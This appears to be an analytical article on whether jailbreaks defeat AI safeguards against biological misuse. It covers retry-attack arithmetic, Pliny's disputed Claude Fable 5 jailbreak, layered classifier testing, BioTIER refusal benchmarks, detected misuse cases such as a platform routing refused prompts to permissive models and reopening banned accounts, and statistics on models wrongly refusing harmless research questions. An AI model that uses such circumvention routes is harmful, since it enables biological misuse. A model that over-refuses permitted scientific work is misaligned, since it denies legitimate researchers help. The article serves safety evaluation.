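Attackers can retry after a failure, so even a 2.9 percent success rate per attempt can give them a good chance of a break. If attempts are independent, the chance that 24 in a row all fail is 0.971^24, or about 49 percent, which leaves about a 51 percent chance of at least one break. At Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2 percent, 11 attempts give the same odds.

Real attempts are not independent, because someone who has found a weakness will keep succeeding and someone who repeats a method that a classifier reliably catches will keep failing. Suppose that 29 of every 100 attackers have a method that works one time in ten and the other 71 have nothing that works, so the average break rate is still 2.9 percent. After 24 attempts, an attacker picked at random has only a 27 percent chance of having broken the model, while one with a working method has a 92 percent chance.

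Gray Swan's figures suggest that skill is spread about as unevenly as that. In its Hazard Hunt contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the average participant, with more than 1,200 attempts, would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Some of the others presumably gave up early, but a single average rate describes neither the experts nor the rest. Success rates also varied widely by model, from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

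The calculation also assumes that the attacker can keep trying after failing. At 2.9 percent, a first break takes about 34 attempts on average, and nearly all of the failed attempts before it are requests for help with a biological weapon that the developer can see. Contest organizers invite people to continue after such a failure, but a lab can close the account. Even if banned users can get back in, as Gleave warned, opening new accounts takes time and leaves more evidence.

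Finally, each break gives the attacker only one answer. FAR.AI's threshold requires 54 answers, so an attacker who had to break the model afresh for each one, with a 2.9 percent chance of success per attempt, would need about 1,860 attempts. A reusable method would remove most of that work, so a low break rate offers little reassurance once somebody has found one. This is why the Institute and FAR.AI search for universal jailbreaks.

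## Does a jailbreak defeat protection against biological misuse?

In June 2026, Pliny and Anthropic disagreed about whether Pliny had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, and soon afterwards Pliny announced on X that it was "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what were supposedly the model's internal instructions.

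According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it had refused, which is possible with nearly every language model. Its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately, so they keep working even when the model complies. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It had reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous material.

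The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 may well have written some of the answers, because the system automatically switched to it when a classifier flagged a request in a sensitive area such as biology or cybersecurity. Outsiders can compare Pliny's screenshots with public sources, but they can't confirm which model wrote each answer, and only Anthropic can search its usage records. Biology wasn't among the subjects SecurityWeek listed, so the screenshots provide no evidence about whether the biology classifier worked.

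A different jailbreak, which Amazon researchers used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, led the US government to put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the method in over 99 percent of cases, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

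### What a jailbreak would have to deliver

Anthropic's reply to Pliny relies on a strict definition of a jailbreak. That suits the company, since few public demonstrations could meet it, but there are good reasons to be strict. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic proposed scoring how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the scoring stops there. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds a notorious software flaw. Finding it would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but it gives an attacker no advantage now that every scanner detects it.

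Anthropic wrote the scale for cybersecurity, but most of the reasoning also applies to biology. A jailbroken model has to offer more than a library or search engine. Its answers have to be accurate, because a novice can't tell which are wrong, and it has to keep helping through the many steps of a biological project. The attacker also has to avoid detection for as long as the work takes. The draft scale leaves out detection, even though detection probably matters more for a project that takes months than for an attack a hacker can finish in an afternoon.

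A jailbreaker who met all these conditions could hardly prove it in public, because the proof would be the dangerous material itself. The lack of a public demonstration is therefore weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Testers who can share their results privately with the labs provide better evidence. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that jailbroken answers can be accurate, at least for models released up to October 2025. However, its experts did not have to avoid detection, as a real attacker would.

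### How much help there is to extract

A jailbreak can't give an attacker more help than the model could provide without safeguards. Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help novices, and their results differed considerably.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, novices with AI scored about 28 percent and those without it about 5 percent. Only a test with long written answers showed no benefit. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, reported that the models' refusals did not seem to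 hinder the novices much.

The other study took place in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of molecular biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that access to AI did not significantly help them finish the core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished, against 6.6 percent of the group with only the internet. That is about four people against five, far too few to rule out a moderate effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, a positive trend that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching.

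The two results are compatible, since a novice can get a better answer from a model and still fail in the laboratory. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities before the trial. A model's high score is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory with its help. But neither study tested the models of late 2026 or measured how much a trained scientist would gain.

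Anthropic believes the newer models are more dangerous. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could give malicious actors significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not find anywhere else. AI companies have a motive to advertise how powerful their products are, but Anthropic acted on its belief by launching the model with almost all biology questions blocked, which annoyed paying customers. The claim rests on Anthropic's own capability assessments, which may not predict success in a laboratory any better than o3's scores did.

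### Testing the layers separately

Anthropic told Pliny that the classifiers still work when the model itself is jailbroken. Outsiders can't easily test this, because customers see only the combined result of all the layers of safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, could test the layers of an OpenAI model separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions that OpenAI supplied before releasing the model on November 17. One had its biological classifiers switched off, one had neither classifiers nor refusal training for biology, and three had the full production safeguards.

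On one hazardous task, the early version without classifiers refused only 2.1 percent of requests. OpenAI's earlier pre-release models had refused every request on the same task, even without classifiers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a repaired version that refused every request. In the versions with production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout.

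These refusals limited access to a very capable model. The early version without classifiers scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 22 percent. That score excludes questions the model refused, so it reflects the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

The result supports Anthropic's general point, since one layer failed almost completely and a customer would still have got nothing. It also reveals a weakness that Anthropic's argument doesn't address. The product would have looked perfect from the outside, but anyone who fooled the classifiers would have met almost no further resistance on this task. SecureBio wants models to keep refusing on their own for this reason, and because developers sometimes switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

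A developer's safeguards can score perfectly on one task and still fail to stop some hazardous questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on a wider set of questions written by SecureBio's experts. The set has 398 hazardous questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Each question is a single message, and the test didn't include the kind of repeated search that FAR.AI ran. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 67 percent of the hazardous questions in the first run and 52 percent when the team repeated the test in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95 percent both times.

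These figures suggest that someone using GPT-5.5 often needed no jailbreak. However, 149 of the hazardous questions concern research that Marshall and colleagues would make available to verified scientists, and OpenAI may have a different policy on what to refuse. The judges checked whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, not whether it was correct. The best-protected models had gaps too. A single theme, which the team keeps secret, accounted for more than 40 percent of the hazardous questions that the four most cautious Claude models answered.

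### The misuse that Anthropic detected

Some evidence on whether attackers have the advantage comes from real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of researchers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of the researchers intended harm. The classifiers blocked the work in only some of the cases, although an Associated Press story was headlined *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

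In one case, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The operator later reworked the platform so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

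Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on a dangerous virus, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block that subject. Anthropic thinks these weaker models gave mostly clerical help. Their safeguards are also weaker. In BioTIER, Sonnet 4 refused only 28 percent of hazardous questions and Haiku 4.5 only 41 percent.

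In the remaining three cases, the classifiers let most of the work through. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, and two other researchers worked on toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were scientists doing new research that could also lead to medicines.

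Those three cases did not depend on defeating the classifier. A trained scientist with a plausible project may find it easier and safer to ask in the ordinary way than to look for a jailbreak. A novice who wants instructions for a known weapon has no such project to present, so the classifiers probably do more to stop novices than experts. Anthropic accepts much of this. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users.

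David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, took a more hopeful view in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He was most encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the misuse. But Anthropic could report only the cases it had found, and since nobody can count the ones it missed, we can't use them to estimate what share of misuse it catches. There is clearly more to find than the five published cases. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

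None of the biology cases involved Fable 5. This could mean that its stricter safeguards worked, but the model was widely available for only about two months of the period covered, and any undetected cases would not appear in the report. Anthropic has tried to make misuse of Fable 5 easier to detect by keeping customers' data for 30 days. It admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this requirement hurts it with customers. The platform in the first case had used a service that kept no data.

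### Switching to another model

The platform operator did what Pliny said a blocked attacker would do and used a different model. BioTIER suggests how easy this is. The most permissive model in the test, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388, so an attacker would hardly need to try another model. No open-weight model refused even half of the questions. An attacker using the four leading closed models that the team retested in July could have got answers to about 60 percent of the questions, none of them from Claude Opus 4.8.

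Developers of closed models can repair their safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. As Struppek and colleagues noted about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak keeps working on those copies indefinitely.

Closed safeguards therefore still protect only the capabilities that the best closed models have and the best open ones lack. Marshall and colleagues think that open-weight models still trail in capability but are catching up. The gap is large in cybersecurity. In tests by the US and UK governments' AI institutes, which NIST published, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The gap may not be the same in biology, where the relevant abilities are different.

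If open-weight models lag by only a few months, they may already have much of the knowledge that closed models withhold. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on FAR.AI's July leaderboard, at about 54 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. An open-weight model that matched it would trail GPT-6.2 Astra by about seven points and still score more than twice as high as the average expert. On this measure, the lag would provide very little protection. It would provide much more if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 can give help that people can't find anywhere else, because an attacker who switched to an open-weight model would then lose that help.

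Even then, safeguards on a closed model can keep a new ability out of general reach only until an open-weight model acquires it. That gives governments some months to prepare the physical controls that Pliny favours. Safeguards also let the developer see who is asking. Anthropic learned about the virus research only because the scientists wanted to use Claude. If they had gone straight to an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have known. Strict blocking can therefore also drive people to models that nobody monitors.

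### The cost to honest users

The results on BioTIER's other 144 questions, which a model should answer, give some support to Pliny's complaint that guardrails mostly burden honest users. Most models answered more than 98 percent of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused a larger share of the hazardous questions than any other model (96.4 percent), answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless ones. The questions it wrongly refused were mostly about subjects close to the dangerous ones, so these refusals would rarely affect a student asking about cell division but would affect a virologist or biosecurity researcher much more often.

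Stronger safeguards don't always block this many harmless questions. Between the two runs of the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing about 46 percent of hazardous questions to about 74 percent, while the share of harmless ones it answered hardly changed. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless questions on October 29 and 56.7 percent a week later, while still refusing about 99 percent of the hazardous ones. Even after that gain, it turned away more than four in ten harmless questions.

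Safeguards can also block the wrong people. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a mix of routine research tasks and tasks that concealed a biological hazard. LatchBio, which took part in the research, wrote in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that models accessed through the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the ones with a hidden hazard. Honest scientists have no reason to disguise their questions, so a safeguard that reacts to alarming words will block them while letting through a careful attacker who avoids those words.

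An Anthropic update in August 2026 cut Fable 5's switches to a weaker model over biology questions by about 85 percent, mainly by allowing more health and educational questions. Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which makes it unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic's solution is to verify professionals' identities and then relax the safeguards for them. This would help honest scientists, but protection would depend more on account controls, which the operator of the banned platform got around within days.
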